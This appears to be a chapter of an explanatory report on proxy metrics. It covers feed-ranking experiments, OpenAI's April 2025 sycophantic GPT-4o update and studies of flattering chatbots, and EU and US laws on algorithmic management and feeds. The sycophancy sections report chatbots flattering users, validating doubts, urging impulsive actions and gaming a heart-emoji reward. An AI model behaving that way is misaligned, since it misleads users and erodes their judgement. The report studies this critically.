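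### Tests of other rankings

Platforms already use some survey data in their rankings, though engagement still dominates. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies include predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that this can make users more likely to stay.

*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. A post about a flood that both Republicans and Democrats find useful would rise, and one that delights only one party would not. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested it alongside other approaches in the largest experiment of this kind that outsiders have run on several platforms at once. A browser extension changed the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers assigned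 people at random to a control group or to one of five rankings:

- one raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- one did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage;
- one replaced political posts with posts that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value;
- one replaced them with posts that contradict stereotypes, such as a liberal group taking a conservative position;
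- one added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect was small, but it came after months of use and during a presidential election. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary rankings on their phones.

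Individually, only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect on hostility: the one that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones, and the one that added news. The two that relied on bridging alone did not. Each ranking had only about 1,300 to 1,450 users, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but for now the case for bridging alone is weaker than the combined result suggests.

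The effect on use was mixed. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. These changes are small enough that a company might accept them. People also reported slightly fewer positive experiences on social media, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in time spent or likes when hostile posts moved down, but they acknowledge that a larger study might detect one. The Decoder reports that both fell slightly.

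Stray and colleagues expect that hostility would fall further if a platform adopted such a ranking, because people who write posts would adapt to it. Those people could also game it. Software that scores posts for compassion and curiosity relies on their wording, so a campaign could learn to phrase an attack as a sympathetic question. A language model's guess about what the average Republican finds valuable is also a proxy that could be exploited, but nobody had a reason to do so during the six months it was tested through a browser extension.

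Another approach is to ask people about their feed as a whole instead of about single posts. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes feeds built from interviews about what each person wants. Participants preferred the feed they had asked for 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. People who set up their feeds through a structured manual procedure showed no clear preference for the result. The interviews seem to have drawn out wishes that the manual procedure missed.

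## ChatGPT in April 2025: user ratings over testers' judgement

A feed can only choose among posts that people have already written, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so one trained on users' reactions can learn to produce whatever gets a good reaction. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some testers had noticed something wrong before the release, but the fault did not show up in any of the company's measurements.

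AI researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them when an honest answer would be more useful.

### How ratings enter a chatbot's training

A chatbot begins as a model trained on large amounts of text. Developers next train it on examples of good replies, written by people or by other models. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Each source of scores is a *reward signal*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It must also decide how much weight to give each signal, much as Facebook decided how many likes a comment was worth.

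Suppose someone shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and has a 40% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. If the thumbs-up chance is added to the main score with a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.68. With a weight of 1, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.2, as it does at any weight above 0.6. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts of the update don't include the real ones.

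*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at Meta in more detail. The researchers trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, so they first trained a separate model to predict how likely a reply was to get one, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later.

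In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than a version trained with no weight on them, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety in offline tests. When training optimised too strongly for hearts, the chatbot kept closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the model had probably learned to produce goodbyes, which is causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. The heart predictions also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them.

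### What OpenAI changed and what its tests found

The April update was to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery they caused.

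OpenAI's tests before release included offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. They also included *A/B tests*, in which the company gives different versions to separate groups of live users and compares how they respond. The results of both generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred the replies of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

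OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it called a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had specifically identified sycophancy as the problem.

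None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. A researcher had already warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and the testers' impressions. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who writes about AI software, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' "vibe checks".

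OpenAI had some reason to trust user ratings over its testers' judgement. A few employees' taste can be a poor guide to what millions of people need, and in the hiring study, the managers who most often overrode a job test made worse hires. But those employers could compare the test with how long people stayed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on an A/B test that also measured approval, so any flattery that raised ratings in training could raise them in the test too.

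An A/B test can reveal a fault that users dislike. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes Meta's work on chatbot characters. Software that predicted users' preferences rated one version above its predecessor in an unusually high 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, but in the live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had optimised too far for the predicted preferences, and from then on aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. At OpenAI, people in the live test liked the faulty version, so the A/B test did not reveal the fault.

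### From release to withdrawal

The update was fully available for about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the behaviour is unacceptable, and late that night changes the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives |
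| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged more serious behaviour, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

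These complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B tests. HH differed from the previous version in other ways that people may have liked, and the most vocal users may not be typical. Users also give a thumbs-up to one reply at a time, and a compliment that is pleasant once can become irritating or suspicious when every idea gets one.

Some of the sycophancy remained after OpenAI withdrew HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored one of those updates, released in late March, and kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. But *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says the restored model was from November 2024. OpenAI says it went back to "the previous GPT‑4o version", which fits the March date better.

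The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are a reason for concern about chatbots that validate whatever a vulnerable person says, but they cover a much longer period than the few days of the April update. They also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

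### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to doing this based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

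The commitment on qualitative signals most directly addresses what went wrong in April, because it gives testers' judgement a formal role that does not depend on a number. The new sycophancy tests are guardrail metrics and can detect only the kinds of flattery their designers include. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction in training, which could discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but not flattery they continue to enjoy.

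The commercial pressure continued. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and better at recognising mental health problems, but some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement", and that when people come back, it shows the chatbot is useful. But return visits are still a proxy for usefulness, because people may also come back for praise.

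### How flattery affects people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether flattering advice changes how people handle conflicts. In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute that an online forum had judged to be their fault, then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering or a critical AI.

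| Flattering AI compared with critical AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The researchers measured willingness to repair the relationship by asking participants whether they agreed that they should apologise, do something to improve matters or change their behaviour. In the second experiment, this willingness fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers recorded only what people intended to do and did not track whether they apologised.

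The live conversations compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and there was no group without an AI. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. Some people may also have preferred the flattering chatbot because the critical one condemned them.

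A later version of the study, published in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 people. The Decoder reports that a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the effect, and neither did telling people the reply came from an AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report a more reassuring result from a larger experiment that did include people without a chatbot. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some didn't use a chatbot.

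The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to push the two sides further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

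Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the chatbot still supplying useful facts and counterarguments, and to people discounting flattery when they expect it. Ordinary flattery therefore doesn't necessarily make advice worse than no advice, but additional flattery removed the benefit. The tasks differ from those in Cheng and colleagues' study, and people may find it harder to discount support for their side of a quarrel than encouragement to buy shares.

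### Why ratings do not correct the fault

A thumbs-down can correct a fault only if the user notices it and minds. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave the flattering AI higher ratings and trusted it more. They used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the flattering AI as for the critical one. If their ratings had served as a reward signal, training would have favoured the flattering AI, which made people less willing to apologise.

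*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and two had instructions to be sycophantic, one more strongly than the other. The researchers first asked each version factual questions and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it from 1 to 5.

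| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Average satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.76 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.41 |

People also found the accurate version less respectful and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Making the model more sycophantic did not significantly improve its ratings, and the strongly sycophantic version ended with only 8.7% correct answers. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have objected to how it disagreed. People did not see the factual test, so they did not knowingly choose wrong answers.

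In a separate test, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails, and the final drafts were about equally good. For a simple task like this, a more candid assistant had no measurable benefit that might have made up for its less agreeable manner.

Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found no demand for extra flattery. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The two studies suggest that people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. A company that follows ratings may therefore avoid adding much more flattery, but its chatbot would also get lower ratings if it became more candid.

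### Flattery in current models

Sycophancy remains common. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024, so the April episode did not lead to a measurable decline across the industry.

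Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on tests where a neutral model would average 50%. The result depends partly on the method. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one widely used test, cites evidence that a model's score changes substantially when the user phrases their view as a question instead of an assertion. It also cites the concern that most studies use software to judge sycophancy without checking whether people would agree. Conlon and Schwardmann did check, and found that their software's judgements of the conversations in their experiment correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

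Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training with people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After learning from example replies, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

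The three models are small, and their developers trained them on prepared pairs of better and worse replies, not on live ratings from millions of users, so the study doesn't test OpenAI's explanation for the sudden change in April. But it suggests that a company could stop using thumbs-up ratings and still have a sycophantic chatbot, unless it also changed the example replies and other text the model learns from.

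## Laws on quotas, human review and feed design

OpenAI's promise to let testers' doubts block a release was voluntary, so the company can drop it. Some governments have written comparable restraints into law. California and New York restrict the quotas warehouses can set for workers. The European Union requires a person to decide whether a delivery or ride-hailing app closes a worker's account. It also requires the largest online platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on a profile of the user.

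### Warehouse quotas in California

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022. It applies to companies with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 at warehouses across the state. These employers have to:

- describe every quota in writing to the workers it applies to, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and any penalty for falling short;
- avoid quotas that stop workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there) or following safety laws;
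- provide up to 90 days of a worker's own speed records if the worker believes a quota has broken these rules and asks for them.

Time a worker spends complying with safety laws has to count as productive time, so a picker who fetches a ladder instead of climbing a shelf should not fall behind on their quota.

The law does not set a maximum speed. If a warehouse expects 300 items an hour over eight working hours, a worker who makes two ten-minute trips to the toilet must average 313 items an hour in the remaining time. If the worker can manage that, the quota has arguably not prevented the trips, even if a year at that pace injures the worker's back. The state would then have to show that the pace itself breaks a safety law. Washington's labour department tried to prove this against Amazon and failed.

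### Whether a ranking is a quota

AB 701 defines a quota as a requirement to work at a specified speed, or to handle a set amount within a defined period, that an employee can be penalized for missing. In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, announced fines of $5.9 million against Amazon for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. Her office counted 59,017 violations over about five months and fined Amazon $100 for each, a total equal to about five minutes of the company's worldwide sales in 2023.

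Amazon appealed, repeating that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers against others at their site. García-Brower replied that the law was meant to prevent exactly this kind of comparison.

The word "specified" gives Amazon's argument some support. Under a rule that flags the slowest 5%, nobody knows the cut-off until the week is over, so Amazon could not tell a picker the number in advance. If the cut-off is 255 items an hour one week and 270 the next, a picker who averages 262 in both weeks is safe in the first and at risk of a write-up in the second.

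But a cut-off that moves with workers' rankings puts at least as much pressure on them as a fixed one. A picker who has met a fixed quota can stop for water, while one who doesn't know the cut-off has to stay well above it to be safe. If rankings did not count as quotas, employers could escape the law by replacing every fixed number with a ranking. Minnesota's 2023 law defines quotas more broadly, to include standards that divide a worker's time into time on tasks and time off them, which seems to cover Amazon's "time off task" measure.

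The California fines were for missing notices, so they don't show whether quotas stopped anyone from taking a break, or whether the law has slowed the work or reduced injuries. A researcher could test the effect on injuries by comparing injury rates in California's warehouses before and after January 2022 with those in states that had no such law. The result would depend on employers keeping honest records, and the law may give them a reason to record fewer injuries, because the commissioner has to consider an investigation if a warehouse's injury rate is at least one and a half times the industry average.

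### The New York investigation

New York passed a similar law on quotas, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in 2022. Its Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act of 2024 requires large warehouse employers to identify and reduce the physical strains that injure workers, such as repeated reaching and lifting. A quota law can miss this risk, because these strains can injure even workers who get every break on time.

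Open Society Foundations (2026) reports in *After Injuries, Amazon Union Members Win a State Investigation into Their Warehouse* that the Amazon Labor Union helped to pass both laws. Amazon workers say the company has sidestepped one and ignored the other. In October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups wrote to the state's labour department (Teamsters, *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS*, 2026). In early November the department opened an investigation into JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers.

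Open Society Foundations supports the union's campaign, so its account is not independent. Opening an investigation is also not a finding against Amazon. One worker in the account, Wajdy Bzezi, had to grab items repeatedly from a metal shelf in 2024. He developed trigger finger, a condition in which a finger locks in one position, and could not work for nearly a year and a half. The newer law is meant to prevent this kind of injury, but it took effect only in June 2025, so his case can't show whether it works.

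### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive leaves platforms free to set their own targets but regulates how they use automated systems. The EU adopted it in 2024 for people who find work through apps, of whom there are about 43 million according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. If a platform controls people's work, the law will presume that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on software apply to self-employed workers too:

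- Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what the main criteria are.
- A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and for a person to review it. The platform must reply within two weeks and correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it cannot.
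- The staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers.

Under these rights, the Deliveroo rider who lost his booking priority after cancelling sessions could have asked for an explanation, and a person would have had to consider his reasons. In the Bologna case, the unions instead had to go to court to get the reasons for absences taken seriously.

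Human review helps less when workers change their behaviour to avoid a penalty. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Human Rights Watch, in research across a dozen countries, found that drivers accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. A driver who accepts such a ride keeps a good rating and has no decision to contest. The ban on undue pressure is more relevant, but a regulator would have to decide how much pressure is undue.

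### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive sets out what EU member states' laws must achieve, and each state then has to pass its own law. The deadline was 2 December 2026. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that the other 23 missed it. Simet and Bacciarelli had named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

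About half of the other countries were debating a law at the start of December, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission, the EU's executive, urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a whistle-blower directive. Until a country has a national law, a courier there generally can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company.

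It is therefore too early to measure the directive's effects, but an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts important decisions that software makes alone. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. The fine can't have rested on a Dutch version of the directive, because the Netherlands was not among the four countries that met the deadline.

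In an earlier Dutch case, Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions to close several drivers' accounts. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. The directive requires trained staff with the authority to override the software, which should make such token review harder to defend.

### Whether reviewers correct the score

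Requiring a human decision helps only if people can recognise when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that requiring oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty system appear safe and lets the organisation blame the employee who approved its output.

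Later experiments on hiring support the first part of this argument. In a Joint Research Centre study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. The professionals were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

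Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. People without recommendations, or with neutral ones, chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, people did too, in up to 90% of cases when the bias was strongest. The participants may have paid less attention than a manager choosing future colleagues would, though a manager with hundreds of applications may not pay much attention either.

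De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reported more encouraging results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Participants in the hiring experiments had much less information besides the recommendation.

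In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one of the earlier experiments, people followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype. The civil servants did not, possibly because their experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud.

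This research suggests that reviewers can catch mistakes when they have information that the software lacks, but otherwise often approve what they see. They also need time to use the information. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had signed denials of more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures.

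Counting how often reviewers overrule the software is not a reliable test of their work. Suppose a platform's software proposes to close 1,000 accounts, and 100 of these closures would be mistakes:

| Reviewer | Mistakes reversed | Correct closures reversed | Total reversals | Mistakes that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examines each case carefully | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Reverses one case in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
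| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A regulator who looked only at the number of reversals could identify a reviewer who approves every decision, but could not tell a careful reviewer from one who reverses decisions at random. Reviewers could also meet a minimum reversal rate without reading any cases. A better test is for independent experts to re-examine a sample of cases, including those where the worker did not appeal, as the American inspector general did with refused Medicare requests.

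Green recommends putting the burden of proof on the organisation. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. Green wrote this for governments, which answer to voters, so a private employer would need another body to give approval. A works council, the elected body that represents employees in many European companies, could do this.

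### Consulting workers

A reviewer can correct one decision at a time, whereas workers who help design a system can change the rule that produces all of them. For example, riders could have told Deliveroo before launch that its attendance score would penalise illness, and the company could have added an illness exemption for all riders.

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that in an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains from the new technology. If this is right, employers have less reason to fear that giving workers a say will make the software useless. But three firms are a very small sample, and firms that agree to such an experiment may already have better relations with their staff than most.

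The German setting also matters because works councils there have a legal right to agree or refuse when an employer wants to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. In a country without this right, workers might hear about a system only after the employer has bought it. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before its installation gives them no real influence, and want unions to bargain over its design. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) reports that UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, also wants workers to take part before new systems arrive.

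### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) points out that the Platform Work Directive's safeguards protect only people who work through platforms. A courier who finds work through an app will therefore have rights that a warehouse picker lacks, even if software scores them both. In a Eurofound survey cited by Finunions, 19% of EU workers said software monitors their performance, 18% said it allocates their tasks and 10% said it determines their working hours.

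Other EU laws protect some of these workers. The AI Act treats certain uses of AI in employment as high-risk and requires human oversight, but it does not cover simpler software outside its definition of AI. The GDPR applies to all kinds of personal data, but Aloisi and De Stefano note that a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets. The French decision on Amazon's scanners had the same limitation.

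The Commission intends to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. It first consulted unions and employers between December 2025 and January 2026, according to the Commission's timeline. A further round ran until 28 September, and the Commission had not then decided whether to propose one directive or several laws, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. As of 9 December 2026, the Commission had not published the proposal but planned to present it on 15 December.

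Journalists have seen leaked drafts, which the Commission can change before it adopts a text. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) describes a draft that would:

- ban algorithms from dismissing workers;
- outlaw emotion tracking;
- let unions request a review of a flawed system, with compensation for any harm.

The drafts would also ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities or monitor their state of mind, according to *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two of the three drafts seen by the news site Politico had safety exemptions, which might allow an employer to check for fatigue. Another provision would leave it to national governments to keep algorithmic management proportionate, in consultation with unions and employers' groups.

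A ban on dismissal by algorithm might change little at a company where a manager already signs the dismissal letters. The right to request a review of the whole system could matter more, because it would let a union challenge an unreasonable target instead of defending one worker at a time.

Any such rights are probably years away. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and countries had until December 2026 to apply it. The Quality Jobs Act also faces political opposition. In December 2025 the European Parliament approved a non-binding resolution that urged the Commission to act on algorithmic management, but only after removing a call for legislation. *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the centre-right European People's Party led the opposition to that call.

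### Employers' objections

Employers' groups mainly object that new rules on algorithmic management overlap with existing law and cost too much to follow. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the laws that already apply to workplace technology in the EU, including the GDPR, the AI Act, and national rules on consulting employees and telling them their working conditions. A company that installs one scheduling program may have to assess it separately under several of these.

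The cost would fall on many small companies as well as Amazon. In an October 2026 survey that Aloisi and De Stefano cite, 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management. Few of them will have a legal department to write a risk assessment for a rota app.

Similar concerns defeated a Californian bill, SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. Under the bill, employers would have had to tell workers about automated systems and could not have relied solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of its cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would apply even to harmless tools and that its restrictions were too broad. He also pointed to new rules from the state's privacy agency. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced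 a successor, SB 947, in early 2026.

The cost objection is much stronger for notices and risk assessments than for dismissals. A café may use a rota program every week but dismiss someone once a year, so asking the owner to spend an hour on that decision is not a heavy burden. Overlap between laws is a reason to combine the assessments they require. It is a weaker reason to reject further rules, since no existing law clearly prevents an employer from setting an unreasonable target.

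### Feeds without profiling

The EU regulates recommender systems mainly through its Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since August 2023 these platforms have had to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. They must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and assess and reduce serious risks from their design, including risks to users' mental health. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

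A feed without profiling can rank posts by something other than date. When the rule took effect, TikTok said that people who turned off personalisation would see popular videos from their region and around the world. Such a feed doesn't take into account that a particular teenager lingers on videos about dieting. But popularity is also a measure of engagement, so a misleading video that attracts millions of views can still rise to the top.

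Users also have to find the option and keep it switched on. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach and to save users' choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

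Even an option that works properly may affect few people, because most keep the default, as they did on X. Those who switch may spend less time on a platform, but the experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram found no change in their political attitudes. The option is therefore more useful for giving people a different feed if they already want one than for remedying division or compulsive use. The American settlement with Meta changes the defaults for teenagers, so it will affect even those who never open the settings.

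The Commission has used the Digital Services Act's rules on risk against features it considers addictive. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching and liking videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and that August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The result came quickly, but the programme was new, so TikTok gave up little by ending it.

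In a broader case about the design of TikTok's main app, the Commission reached the preliminary view in February 2026 that the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. It considered the app's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss and suggested that TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. TikTok called the findings false and without merit. The findings are not a final decision, and TikTok has the right to respond to them.

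The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These could serve as guardrail metrics. A fall in use after midnight would be better evidence of improvement than a fall in total viewing, because someone still scrolling at two in the morning is probably losing sleep. But TikTok could also reduce use after midnight by sending more notifications at nine in the evening, so the Commission would need to check use during the rest of the day too.
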